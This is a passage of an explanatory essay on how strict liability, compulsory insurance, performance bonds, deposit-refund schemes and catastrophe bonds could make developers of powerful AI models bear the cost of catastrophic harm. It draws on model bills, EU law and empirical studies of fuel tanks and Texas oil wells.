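In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft law for American states to adopt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes that their most powerful models cause. It would cover companies that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in a training run, a figure that the draft leaves in brackets for each state to settle. A harm would count as catastrophic if, within twelve months, it

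- killed at least 100 people,
- seriously injured or sickened at least 500, or
- damaged more than 1 billion dollars' worth of property.

Significant disruption of critical infrastructure would also count.

The bill would make a developer that releases weights liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe within five years of the release, including one involving a model that someone else derived from those weights. Victims could sue within six years of discovering the injury. The bill would exempt hosts, companies that build on the model, universities and ordinary users, but not from liability under other laws. If several large developers contributed to a model, a victim could collect full damages from any one of them, even if another is bankrupt.

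The argument for holding AI developers strictly liable is that outsiders cannot see how much care they take. The Future of Life Institute argues, in its summary of the bill *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), that victims cannot prove negligence when the relevant decisions are hidden inside a few companies' laboratories. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes leading developers' safety practices as too opaque for outsiders to check. The Institute's companion bill, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), would bring the same companies under existing product liability law.

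The catastrophe bill would not help the hospital that lost 1,000,000 dollars, because its loss is far below the threshold. The bill also would not directly cover the developers of many of the smaller models that people run at home, which take much less computation to train. But if a small model derives from a larger one, the larger model's developer could be liable. The bill counts distillation, or training one model on another's output, as a form of derivation. Read literally, it might make a company liable for harm caused by a model that a rival distilled from its closed model without permission, unless a court found the link too remote.

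The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 covers smaller harms. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Earlier releases stay under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software.

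The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who posts a model online would owe nothing under the directive. A company that builds that model into a product it sells is liable for defects in the model as well as in the rest of the product. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer.

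It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives weights away to win customers for its paid services, since that looks commercial even though the download is free. Many open-weight models may not qualify as free and open-source software, because their licences restrict use or their makers keep secret some of how the models were made. The directive compensates only individuals, so patients hurt by the break-in might have a claim, but the hospital would not. The patients would still have to show that the model was defective, although courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect when proof is excessively difficult.

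### The case against making developers pay

The law sometimes makes one party pay for another's wrongdoing that it should have guarded against, though courts seldom blame a shop for selling a burglar his crowbar. The most common objection to making AI developers pay is that they should not answer for other people's crimes. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators are liable for what third parties do if the operators' security was inadequate, and conclude that AI companies should likewise answer for misuse. Under the European directive, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when both a defect and a third party's act contributed to the damage.

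The nuclear comparison is limited because an operator can guard its fuel every day, while a developer cannot guard weights it has already released. The comparison therefore best supports a duty to test and decide carefully before release. American law also caps what nuclear operators owe, but the model bill includes no such cap for developers.

Another objection is that developers would stop releasing weights. Gomes reports that only 30 countries have public cloud data centres with the chips AI needs, so elsewhere a model that people can download and adapt may be the only practical way to avoid depending on a foreign provider. Restrictions could also drive people towards unsupervised channels.

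Making developers pay for harm can deter them from releasing models that would benefit society overall. A firm that sells a dangerous product can add the expected harm to its price, but a free download has no price. Suppose a release would be worth 100 million dollars to users around the world and 5 million to its developer, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe costing 10 billion. The expected harm is 10 million dollars, so society would gain 95 million from the release. A developer that had to pay for the harm would expect to lose 5 million, so it would not release the weights.

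Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, defend liability against the charge that it stifles innovation. They argue that liability costs companies little if the risk turns out to be small, and that it lets a legislature act without first settling how dangerous AI is. They add that excessive litigation is least likely when the trigger is rare and clear, as it is for extreme harms. These are good reasons to limit liability to catastrophes, but they don't remove the gap in the example between what the developer gains and what everyone else gains. A government could close that gap by paying developers for valuable releases while keeping them liable, so that they still have a reason to be careful.

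The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, takes the opposite approach. A developer would not be liable for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Weil and Arnold had already argued against such arrangements because they give companies little reason to take precautions that the law does not expressly require. The state can check whether a company has published a protocol more easily than it can check how carefully the company follows it.

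The hardest objection to answer is that many developers are difficult for American courts to reach. The best open-weight model in Raschka's December 2026 comparison was Chinese, and the best American one trailed it by 84 days. A court in an American state could order a Chinese company to pay, but the money would be hard to collect unless the company had property or customers in the United States. If liability persuaded only American developers to stop releasing weights, anyone planning a crime could download a Chinese model that was at least as good.

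Some foreign developers have something to lose, such as a cloud business or paying customers abroad. For products sold in Europe, the directive lets victims claim from the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU. A free download may have no importer, and the model bill exempts the host, the obvious local party to claim from instead.

Even when courts can reach a developer, the harm may not be traceable to it, or it may be unable to pay. Weil and Arnold expect that people will generally be able to attribute AI harms to particular systems. That is plausible for a chatbot whose provider keeps records, but much less so for a model that someone ran on a private computer and then deleted. Compensation for 100 deaths might not bankrupt a large AI company, but an engineered epidemic could cost more than any company owns. Liability for the epidemic would then deter the company no more than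 liability for a smaller, equally likely disaster that would also bankrupt it.

Weil has proposed a way round this in separate work. When a developer's system causes a smaller harm through a failing that could have led to a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. The developer would pay while it still had the money, but the court would have to estimate the cost of a disaster that had not happened.

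## Having an insurer watch instead

A liability insurer promises to pay the damages its customer owes. Suppose the firm with the chemical tank has assets worth 600,000 dollars and buys a policy that covers a judgment of 4,000,000 dollars. Its neighbours can then collect in full. The insurer loses money whenever the tank leaks, so it has a reason to find out whether anyone checks the seals.

A state inspector may need a warrant to enter private premises, but an insurer needs only its customer's consent, and it can refuse to sell a policy without it. However, an insured firm has less to lose from a leak, and so less reason to prevent one. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's scrutiny prevents more harm than the firm's weaker incentive causes.

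### What an insurer can do

An insurer can charge careful customers less, but only if it can tell who is careful before anything goes wrong. It can also set a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer still has to pay. A deductible encourages care even if the insurer sees only the harm, but not if the customer has no money to pay it.

The insurer can also set conditions, such as a daily log of seal checks, and can send someone to inspect the tank or fit a sensor to it. It can refuse to cover a rusty tank, or refuse to pay after a leak if the firm broke the conditions. Refusing to pay lets the insurer investigate only after accidents, which is cheap, but the neighbours must then collect from a firm that may be unable to pay.

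### When compulsory cover makes firms more careful

Firms that could not pay for the harm they might cause have little reason to buy liability insurance, since they would be paying to cover liability they would otherwise escape. A legislature can require them to buy it. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) showed that this requirement tends to make firms more careful if insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful if insurers cannot.

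In the tank example, with damages multiplied by four, an insurer that covers the whole judgment expects to pay 10% × 25% × 4,000,000 = 100,000 dollars a year if the firm skips the nightly checks. If the firm does the checks, the insurer expects to pay 2% × 25% × 4,000,000 = 20,000 dollars. If the insurer can see the checks, it can offer a discount of up to 80,000 dollars, and the firm spends 30,000 on checks to get it. If the insurer can't see them, it has to charge every firm the same, and no firm gains by checking.

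| What the firm owns | No insurance | Full cover, insurer sees the checks | Full cover, insurer cannot see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | Skips them (they would save 12,000) | Checks (saves 80,000) | Skips them (they would save nothing) |
| 2,000,000 | Checks (saves 40,000) | Checks (saves 80,000) | Skips them (they would save nothing) |

The bottom right cell shows how compulsory insurance can make leaks more likely. The richer firm used to check its seals because it had 2,000,000 dollars to lose. Once the law makes it buy full cover from an insurer that cannot see whether it checks, it stops, and leaks become five times as likely. A deductible of at least 1,500,000 dollars would restore its incentive, but the poorer firm could not pay that much.

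Most of the statutes Shavell examined avoid part of this problem by letting a firm count its own assets towards the required sum and insure only the rest. The richer firm still has nearly all its own money at stake and keeps checking. However, paying the premium leaves a firm with less to lose. Without insurance, a firm with 1,510,000 dollars would check, because the checks would save it 30,200 dollars. After it pays a premium of 12,500 dollars, they would save it only 29,950, which is less than they cost, so it stops.

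Even an insurer that cannot see whether the firm checks its tank does some good, because it makes the firm pay for the risk of running the tank at all. If the tank earned only 20,000 dollars a year, a premium of 100,000 dollars would lead the poorer firm to close it, whereas under liability alone the firm kept it open.

Instead of requiring insurance, the state could bar anyone with less than 1,500,000 dollars from running a tank. Everyone who remained would check the seals, but the poorer firm would have to close even if its tank were worth 200,000 dollars a year. If an insurer could see whether the firm checked the seals, the firm could stay open by paying 50,000 dollars a year for the premium and the checks together. Shavell proved that the best insurance requirement beats the best asset requirement when insurers can observe care. When they cannot, either requirement may be better.

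His model assumes that insurers have no administrative costs. In the example, the checks reduce expected claims by 80,000 dollars and cost 30,000, so the arrangement is worthwhile as long as the insurer can verify the checks for less than 50,000 a year.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan

The best evidence that insurers can reduce harm comes from petrol stations. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks, usually with cover of at least 1 million dollars per leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds that gave owners this cover for a flat fee, typically about 100 dollars a year per tank, whether the tank was rusting steel or new fibreglass.

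By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, while Michigan closed its own to new claims and sent owners to private insurers from July 1995. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) uses this difference to compare the states.

Private insurers priced by risk. In 1997 two of them charged $825 and $1,320 a year for a new three-tank fibreglass system, and $3,800 and $5,610 for a bare steel one from 1975. A third refused to cover the steel system.

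In Michigan, yearly leaks fell from 6.51 per 100 sites in 1990–94 to 2.56 in 1996–2003. In Illinois, they fell from 5.23 to 2.82. Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Over eight years, that meant more than 3,000 avoided leaks, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up. About half of the extra improvement came from stations that stayed open throughout, and the other half came from leak-prone stations closing faster.

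Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it may have had more room to improve. Owners with private insurance also had a new reason to hide leaks, because one large insurer raised premiums by 10% to 20% after a leak. Yin and colleagues think concealment is unlikely to explain the result, since inspectors test the ground when a tank closes and the fine for not reporting was $11,000 a day. They still call for others to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their funds.

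The study compares insurance priced by risk with insurance at a flat price. Every owner in it was insured, so it does not show that either kind is safer than liability alone. But it suggests that the public funds made poor use of their power to refuse payment. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency told Yin and colleagues that states did not always withhold payment from owners who broke the technical rules, partly because the spill would then stay in the ground.

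The insurers in Michigan also had an easy job. A tank's age, material and number of walls predict leaks, rarely change, and appear in its records, so they could price the risk well without watching anyone's daily conduct.

### Why cyber insurers found it harder

Companies buy cyber insurance against data theft, ransom demands and the lawsuits that follow. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the market grow, hoping insurers would discover which defences worked and reward customers for using them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) write in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* that the market grew but did little for security.

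Insurers mostly relied on questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used two-step logins while leaving them off for some old accounts. Insurers could not judge a company's defences, so most set premiums by revenue and industry and gave no discount for better security. They also had poor data, since many victims never reported attacks and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers.

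This resembles the insurer in the tank example that cannot observe the conduct it covers, but the evidence is weaker than in the fuel-tank study. Schwarcz and Wolff describe the history of an industry and have no comparison group to show how secure companies would have been without insurance.

Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously and agree on requiring certain defences, including two-step logins. He adds that even a crude premium rises with the size of a business, so it discourages excessive activity even when it doesn't make anyone more careful. This is the same benefit as closing the tank that earns only 20,000 dollars. It matters less when the activity is worth having but people do it carelessly.

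### Trout's two questions

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI, but he states that the company did not fund his research. His longer paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025), sets out a way to predict when insurance will reduce harm despite moral hazard.

He first asks how badly people's incentives were distorted before they bought insurance. Some firms could not pay for the harm they might cause, some are racing their rivals, and some expect a government bailout or are overconfident. If incentives were already good, insurance can only weaken them. He expects insurance to have the most room to improve incentives where rare catastrophes would hurt outsiders, because customers will often pay for a safer product when they face the danger themselves.

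He then asks whether insurers can correct the distortion. The answer depends on the type of customer, risk and insurer, and on how the insurance market works. Small petrol stations pass both tests because many could not afford a large clean-up and their tanks were easy to assess. Cyber insurers had a similar opportunity but, according to Schwarcz and Wolff, mostly could not take it.

Trout applies this to the companies that train the most powerful AI models. He finds strong distortions but doubts that insurers will correct them unless the state steps in. Nobody has data on AI catastrophes, but Trout points out that nuclear insurers had almost none on serious reactor incidents either. In the 1970s they still estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of running a reactor, which was roughly right, while a government report from the time had estimated one per 20,000. But an insurer can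 inspect a reactor, which stays in one place, whereas an AI company may replace its best model within months.

### AI cover in 2026

For now, many insurers are preparing to stop covering AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that more than 60 American insurance groups applied this year to exclude AI from business policies. By April, state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, an insurer would not have to establish whether the customer used AI.

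Insurers are retreating partly because they cannot see which models their customers run, or for what purpose. In a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London market, insurers said they were often unsure whether a customer was using AI in its ordinary business. Open-weight models make this harder to find out, because a company that runs a model on its own workstation has only the records it chose to keep, while a company that uses a closed model can show bills and the provider's logs.

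Some insurers sell cover for AI. Munich Re will pay if a model's error rate rises above an agreed level, so it needs to measure only the result. AIUC requires customers to pass an outside party's tests every quarter. But specialist insurers cover at most 25 to 50 million dollars per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about 300 million dollars of cover for AI risks, while a single copyright settlement cost Anthropic 1.5 billion.

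The retreat may be less drastic than the filings suggest. *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) noted in November that some of the groups had not put their exclusions into effect. In October the head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, said there had been very few AI claims so far (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

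CSIS treats the exclusions mainly as a threat to the spread of AI. Their effect on hidden conduct depends on the customer's wealth. A company that could pay damages becomes more careful when it loses its cover, because it bears the whole loss again. A company that could not pay becomes little or no more careful, and its victims lose the insurer's money.

### Insurers in place of auditors

Several American bills would have states license private auditors, called independent verification organisations, to check AI developers. Connecticut will license up to five in a trial from July 2027. In most versions the developer chooses and pays its auditor.

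Weil (2026) objects in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that developers will pick lenient auditors, much as banks shopped around for good credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. He would require developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates the risk loses money, so it has a reason to assess the risk carefully, and it could hire the same experts an auditor would. The state would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent.

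CSIS replies that the state would license the auditors and that the state bills forbid the auditors' staff to own shares in the companies they check. (Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the auditing model, funded the CSIS report.) Weil answers that a state able to second-guess the auditors' technical judgments would hardly need them. This is a strong point, but it applies less to insurers, because regulators already know how to check whether an insurer can pay claims.

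But an insurer's money is limited too, so its premium doesn't reflect any part of a disaster's cost that it couldn't pay. Weil accepts this and would limit compulsory insurance to harms that private insurers can pay for, with public oversight of the rest. He argues that precautions against ordinary harms, such as guarding models against theft and containing them during tests, also make catastrophes less likely.

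That argument is weaker for open-weight models, since neither precaution helps once a developer has published the weights. Weil would treat a decision to publish as a reason for the insurer to reassess the developer. The insurer could insist on more testing or charge more, but this is its last chance to influence how people use that version. Commercial policies usually run for a year, while people may use the weights for many years. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would hold developers liable for five years after release. A law like that needs to specify who insures the fifth year.

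Trout proposes a narrower insurance mandate that covers only the few leading developers, and only for catastrophes. He would have them form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because that moves money within one company and gives no outsider a reason to watch it. A mutual's members understand the technology and would lose money from each other's mistakes. But they would also share an interest in low premiums and lax standards, so the state would still have to check that the mutual held enough money.

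Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will make AI much safer. They would rather have the state set rules in advance that require audits, tests and reports of harm. The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because insurers need those reports to set their prices.

### Losses beyond one firm's means

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, suggests that if a leading developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the harm, the other leading developers should cover the rest. Suppose five developers own 40 billion dollars each and one causes 120 billion of harm. It would pay its 40 billion, and the other four would pay 20 billion each if they were equally risky. Riskier developers would owe more, under a formula that might count their computing power, the size of their models and their revenue from AI.

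Each developer would then have a reason to watch its rivals and share safety research with them. The developers would together pay no more than the damage, whereas the farms around Segerson's lake could owe ten times the damage.

A developer might take more risks if its rivals would share the cost. Friedman's simplest answer is that nobody else pays until the developer at fault has nothing left, so it has as much to lose as before. He is less sure this is wise when the bankrupt firm is the one best placed to prevent further harm, and suggests a fixed threshold as an alternative.

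Rival developers understand the technology better than any official, but they may not see enough of each other's work, because they keep their methods secret. Friedman suggests exempting them from competition law so that they could agree on safety practices. The scheme would also miss developers that the courts cannot reach, including many of those that publish the best open-weight models. It takes effect only after a court has held someone liable, so it does nothing about harm that nobody can trace.

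CSIS prefers to add the government as the payer of last resort. It cites an industry sketch in which private insurers would pay roughly the first 500 million dollars, an industry fund would pay up to tens of billions, and the federal government would cover losses beyond that. American nuclear power has a similar arrangement, but it covers about a hundred reactors at known addresses, whereas CSIS notes that companies have built AI models into millions of business processes.

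### People who never buy a policy

An anonymous person who downloads a model and runs it at home buys no insurance. Compulsory cover depends on someone being able to demand proof of it. Michigan could demand proof for fuel tanks because it knew where they were, but nobody has to show a policy to copy a file. Even if the law required insurance, a person planning a crime would ignore it, and insurers do not generally cover deliberate crimes.

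Insurers can insure the developer before it releases the weights, a company that hosts the model, and a business that runs it on its own machines and wants cover. They can also insure potential victims. If a hospital buys cover against cyberattacks, its insurer has a reason to check the hospital's defences, and can do so without knowing who might attack or which model they would use.

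## Taking the money beforehand: bonds and deposits

Insurance makes it more likely that victims get paid, but someone still has to find the culprit and win a claim. A state can instead collect money from everyone who takes up a risky activity and give it back to those who show that they left no damage. Someone who dumps waste at night then loses his money even if nobody catches him.

### The performance bond

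An authority sets a sum and a condition, for example that the soil under a chemical tank must be clean when the tank closes. The firm deposits the sum or buys a surety bond, which is a promise by an insurer or a bank to pay it. When the firm closes the tank, it has the soil tested and gives the authority the results. The authority returns the deposit if the soil is clean, and spends the money on cleaning up if the soil is contaminated or the firm has disappeared.

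A firm that expects a lawsuit may gain by closing down first, but if it has posted a bond, that money is still there after it closes. The state also doesn't need to monitor a storage tank in use if it can test the soil afterward. Bonds therefore suit conduct whose results last long enough to inspect, such as sealing a well or replanting mined land.

In the tank example, the nightly checks are worth their cost to the firm only if it has at least 1,500,000 dollars to lose. A bond of that size, lost whenever a claim succeeds, therefore gives the firm a reason to check its seals. Requiring the firm to own the same sum would give it the same incentive, but its owner could take the money out before anyone discovered a leak.

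Locking up the money costs the firm the difference between what it could have earned by investing it and what the deposit earns. If the difference is 3% a year, the bond costs 45,000 dollars a year. The checks save society 50,000 dollars a year more than they cost, so the bond is barely worthwhile. At 6%, the bond costs 90,000 dollars a year, which is more than that benefit. If the firm was rich enough that it would have checked its seals without a bond, the whole cost is wasted.

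The bond has to be this large because three quarters of leaks never lead to a successful claim. If the firm instead gets its money back only after a soil test that would reveal any leak, a bond of 375,000 dollars is enough, because the checks make a leak eight percentage points less likely each year and so save the firm 8% of the bond. Even the firm with 600,000 dollars could post that. At 6%, the bond costs 22,500 dollars a year, which leaves 27,500 of the 50,000 to pay for tests. Making the firm prove that its soil is clean cuts the bond by three quarters, but only because a cheap and reliable test exists.

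### Deposits on things people might dump

A deposit-refund scheme applies the same idea to many small purchases. A dealer adds 200 dollars to the price of each drum of solvent, and a depot pays 200 dollars to anyone who brings back a drum of used solvent. Suppose proper disposal costs a workshop 50 dollars in time and transport. Pouring the solvent down the drain would normally save that 50 dollars, but under the scheme the workshop also forfeits the 200-dollar refund, for a net loss of 150 dollars. The state has to monitor the dealer and the depot, but not how each workshop disposes of its solvent.

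If dumping a drum does 200 dollars of harm, economists would usually recommend a tax of 200 dollars on each dumped drum, but nobody could collect it. Fullerton and Wolverton (2000) showed in *Two Generalizations of a Deposit-Refund System* that a charge on purchase plus a refund for proper disposal can have exactly the same effect. If the charge and refund are both 200 dollars, someone who returns a drum pays nothing after the refund and someone who dumps it pays 200 dollars, as under the tax. The state also receives the same income. If workshops buy 1,000 drums and return 900, it collects 200,000 dollars and refunds 180,000, leaving the 20,000 it would have raised by taxing the 100 dumped drums.

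Their result covers any kind of pollution, not only things that people can carry back to a depot. Let *h* be the harm from one more unit of dumping. Let *q*<sub>d</sub> be the extra output a firm gets from dumping one more unit, and *q*<sub>c</sub> the extra output from one more unit of clean disposal or pollution control. The right charges are then

charge per unit of output = *h* / *q*<sub>d</sub>

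refund per unit of clean activity = *h* × *q*<sub>c</sub> / *q*<sub>d</sub>

The ratio *q*<sub>c</sub>/*q*<sub>d</sub> is the amount of dumping that one unit of clean activity replaces. One drum returned replaces one drum dumped, so the refund equals the harm. If a unit of pollution control replaces only half a unit of emissions, the refund is half the harm.

The scheme needs both the charge and the refund. The charge makes workshops buy less solvent, but without the refund they would have no reason to dispose of it properly. A refund alone would make solvent cheaper to use, so workshops would buy more of it.

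The refund can also be a free service. Fullerton and Wolverton give the example of a town that collects rubbish free and pays for it from sales tax, much as the Minnesota counties paid for drop-off sites. A fee for each bag would instead encourage households to burn their rubbish to avoid paying. Fullerton and Kinnaman (1993), in *Garbage, Recycling, and Illicit Burning or Dumping*, found that when people can burn or dump waste, the best collection fee may be negative, meaning that people are paid to hand their rubbish over.

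Fullerton and Wolverton warn that a large deposit refund may tempt people to steal waste, and that goods crossing a border need special treatment because the deposit must also apply to imports. If a firm emits several pollutants, the charge has to match the most harmful one, and the state pays partial refunds for the others. The depot also has to check what people bring in, or a workshop could pour away half its solvent and top up the drum with water. States mostly use deposits for objects that are easy to recognise, such as the drink containers, car batteries and tyres listed in *Deposit-Refund Systems in Practice and Theory* (2011).

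### Oil wells in Texas

Bonds suit oil wells because anyone can check later whether the owner plugged the well. When a well stops producing, the owner is supposed to plug it with cement, which costs thousands of dollars. If the owner goes out of business first, the well becomes an orphan and may leak into groundwater until the state plugs it. Fines were a poor deterrent in Texas, where in 2001 and 2002 the state failed to collect about two thirds of the penalties it imposed on producers, mostly because the firms had closed and had no assets.

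In June 2001 Texas passed a law that required every oil and gas producer to post a bond. Until then, firms with a good record could pay $100 a year instead, and most producers did. Under the new law, a firm could post either $2 per foot of well depth or a blanket bond of $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99, and $250,000 for 100 or more.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the law's effects by comparing firms that had to comply at different times. Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its yearly licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. Firms could not choose their renewal month, which depended on when they had first registered. Boomhower could therefore compare firms that renewed just before the rule began with those that renewed just after. He could also compare, in the same month, the output of firms that already had a bond with that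 of firms that had not yet renewed.

The rule drove out small producers. Boomhower's *Online Appendix* to the article estimates that 28% of the smallest fifth of firms left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, 7% left each year. Across all firms, the rule added five to seven percentage points to a normal exit rate of about 10%. Among the smallest 80% of firms, those that stayed cut output by about 5%, while the largest producers did not cut theirs.

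The earlier version of the study, in Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), found that the firms that left had broken environmental rules 42% more often per well than those that stayed. Other operators took over about 88% of the departing firms' leases, so most of the oil was still produced, but by more careful operators.

Environmental damage fell after the law. Firms that closed left 65% fewer orphan wells per lease, and violations of water-protection rules fell by about 25%. Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of a well's pressure, fell by 69%, or by 51% relative to neighbouring Louisiana. This part of the evidence is weaker, because it mostly compares Texas before and after the law, and something else could have changed at the same time. Boomhower found that the Texas regulator's other rule changes in 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural.

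The bonds were small compared with the damage. At the average depth of 3,300 feet, $2 a foot comes to $6,600 a well, while Boomhower's rough estimate of the harm from an orphan well is $119,900. The bonds probably worked because 97% of the firms with bonds bought them from an insurer or a bank instead of depositing cash. The sellers typically charged 1% to 2.5% of the bond a year, but could charge more than 10% to 15% if a firm was short of money or had a poor record. A firm with five wells and a $25,000 bond would pay $500 a year at 2% and $3,750 at 15%. A seller that has to pay the state will also try to recover the money from the firm, so the firm still has something to lose. The Texas results are therefore stronger evidence for bonds combined with an insurer's scrutiny than for cash deposits.

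### Why bonds fall short

Legislators often set bonds too low and then leave them unchanged. The minimum bond for an oil and gas lease on federal land in the United States stayed at $10,000 from 1960 to 2024. In 2019 the government held an average of $2,122 in bonds per well, while clean-up cost an average of $71,000 (Taxpayers for Common Sense, 2025). The minimum is now $150,000 per lease, or $500,000 for all the wells a firm operates in one state (Taxpayers for Common Sense, 2026). The statewide bond would pay to clean up seven average wells, and an operator may have hundreds.

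Bonds have also fallen short in Texas, where they covered only a sixth of the state's clean-up costs in 2015 (Pulitzer Center, 2021). *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that the state now has a record number of orphan wells, more than 11,000, and more than 159,000 inactive wells that could join them.

Owners can also sell a well before the clean-up is due. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that firms often sell low-earning wells, especially to firms with lower revenue. Wells that are sold later produce about as much as others but are less likely to be plugged. A regulator could prevent this by refusing to approve a sale until the buyer posts a bond for the full cost of the clean-up.

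Larger bonds have problems too. In *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (1991; journal version 1993), Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy drew on research into deposits that employers take from workers to deter shirking. They identified moral hazard, shortage of cash and legal restrictions as the main limits.

A bond requirement keeps out firms that are short of cash, whether they are careful or careless. The firm with 600,000 dollars cannot post a bond of 1,500,000 dollars from its own funds, however well it looks after its tank, and a lender who cannot tell how careful it is will charge it as much as it would charge a careless firm.

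An authority that keeps forfeited bonds gains by finding fault. This moral hazard can make a firm fear losing its deposit unfairly. Letting an independent arbiter decide, and giving the money to someone else, reduces this fear. But the arbiter still needs evidence, and there may be none in the case of farm run-off, an example from Shogren and colleagues. If fertiliser reaches a lake surrounded by ten farms, nobody knows whose bond to take. Courts may also refuse to enforce a forfeit that is much larger than the loss.

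Harm that appears late makes a bond more expensive, because the authority has to hold the money until any damage would have shown. If solvent can take ten years to reach a well, a firm that runs its tank for ten years has to leave its bond in place for twenty. At 3% a year, the 1,500,000-dollar bond costs 900,000 in total. That is 90,000 for each year the tank operates, more than the 50,000 a year that the checks are worth.

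### Catastrophe bonds

Unlike a performance bond, which puts at risk the money of the person whose conduct matters, a catastrophe bond puts investors' money at risk. Insurers use catastrophe bonds mainly for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors pay into a separate company, which keeps the money in safe assets, and the insurer pays them a yearly sum called a coupon. If a stated disaster occurs, some or all of the money pays for the damage. Otherwise the investors get it back when the bond ends.

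Reti and Weil propose a version for AI developers in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). They assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year. Because nobody can estimate the risk well, investors would also want four to six times that amount as a reward for bearing it:

coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

If five leading developers each paid about 10 million dollars a year, the combined 50 million would buy 350 to 500 million dollars of cover. Expected payouts would be 7 to 10 million a year, so the developers would pay five to seven dollars for each dollar of expected payouts. Investors might demand even more, since an AI disaster would probably also lower the value of the AI shares they own, whereas a hurricane has little effect on share prices.

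An alternative design, the AI risk bond, covers more ordinary failures, such as a system that keeps making confident errors. Each developer writes its own definition of the failure that would cost investors their money, and auditors rate the developer. In a simplified model, investors buy only if

(1 − *P*) × *u*(*R*) = *u*(*r*)

where *P* is the chance of the failure, *R* the return on the bond if no failure occurs, *r* the return on a safe investment, and *u* the value that a cautious investor puts on a return. A developer that investors consider safer can offer a smaller *R*, and so can one that discloses enough to make a very bad outcome seem less likely. The equation shows how the price would follow investors' beliefs, but it does not show that those beliefs would be accurate.

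### Testing the AI bonds

Both designs need a trigger, the event that releases the money. Reti and Weil consider three. Payment after a court judgment would be accurate but slow. Payment after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would be quick, but it is hard to choose an event that reliably signals a catastrophe. Payment when losses across the industry pass a threshold would avoid arguments over whose model was responsible, but would weaken each developer's incentive. They suggest setting the money aside as soon as a measurable event occurs and paying it out after a court confirms liability.

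Insurers can use wind speed as a trigger for hurricane bonds because strong winds cause the damage. AI has no accepted equivalent. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) says this is why no market for AI catastrophe bonds has formed, and notes that a trigger such as an outage at an AI provider may not match the losses that follow.

The risk bond also lets developers write their own triggers, which is a problem because investors lose money only when the trigger is met. A narrow trigger therefore makes *P* smaller and the bond cheaper, though the bond's advocates expect investors to demand a higher return if the trigger is too narrow. A developer could pay less by choosing an event that almost never happens, which would leave most victims with nothing, so a regulator would have to set the trigger instead.

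Selling a risk also weakens the seller's reason to reduce it. Reti and Weil propose tying each developer's coupon to an independent index of its safety practices. But a developer paying 10 million dollars a year in coupons would save only about 5 million by halving its risk, which is little compared with the hundreds of millions they note leading developers already spend each year on safety research and compliance. The index also needs auditors with access to the company's internal information. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) concludes that catastrophe bonds cannot replace standards, underwriting and audits.

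The bonds would be too small to cover a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's model bill counts property damage as catastrophic only above 1 billion dollars, at least twice what the whole scheme would initially hold. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between 3 and 5 billion dollars within years. But investors have to put up all the cover in advance, so 100 billion dollars of cover would cost 10 to 14 billion a year at Reti and Weil's prices.

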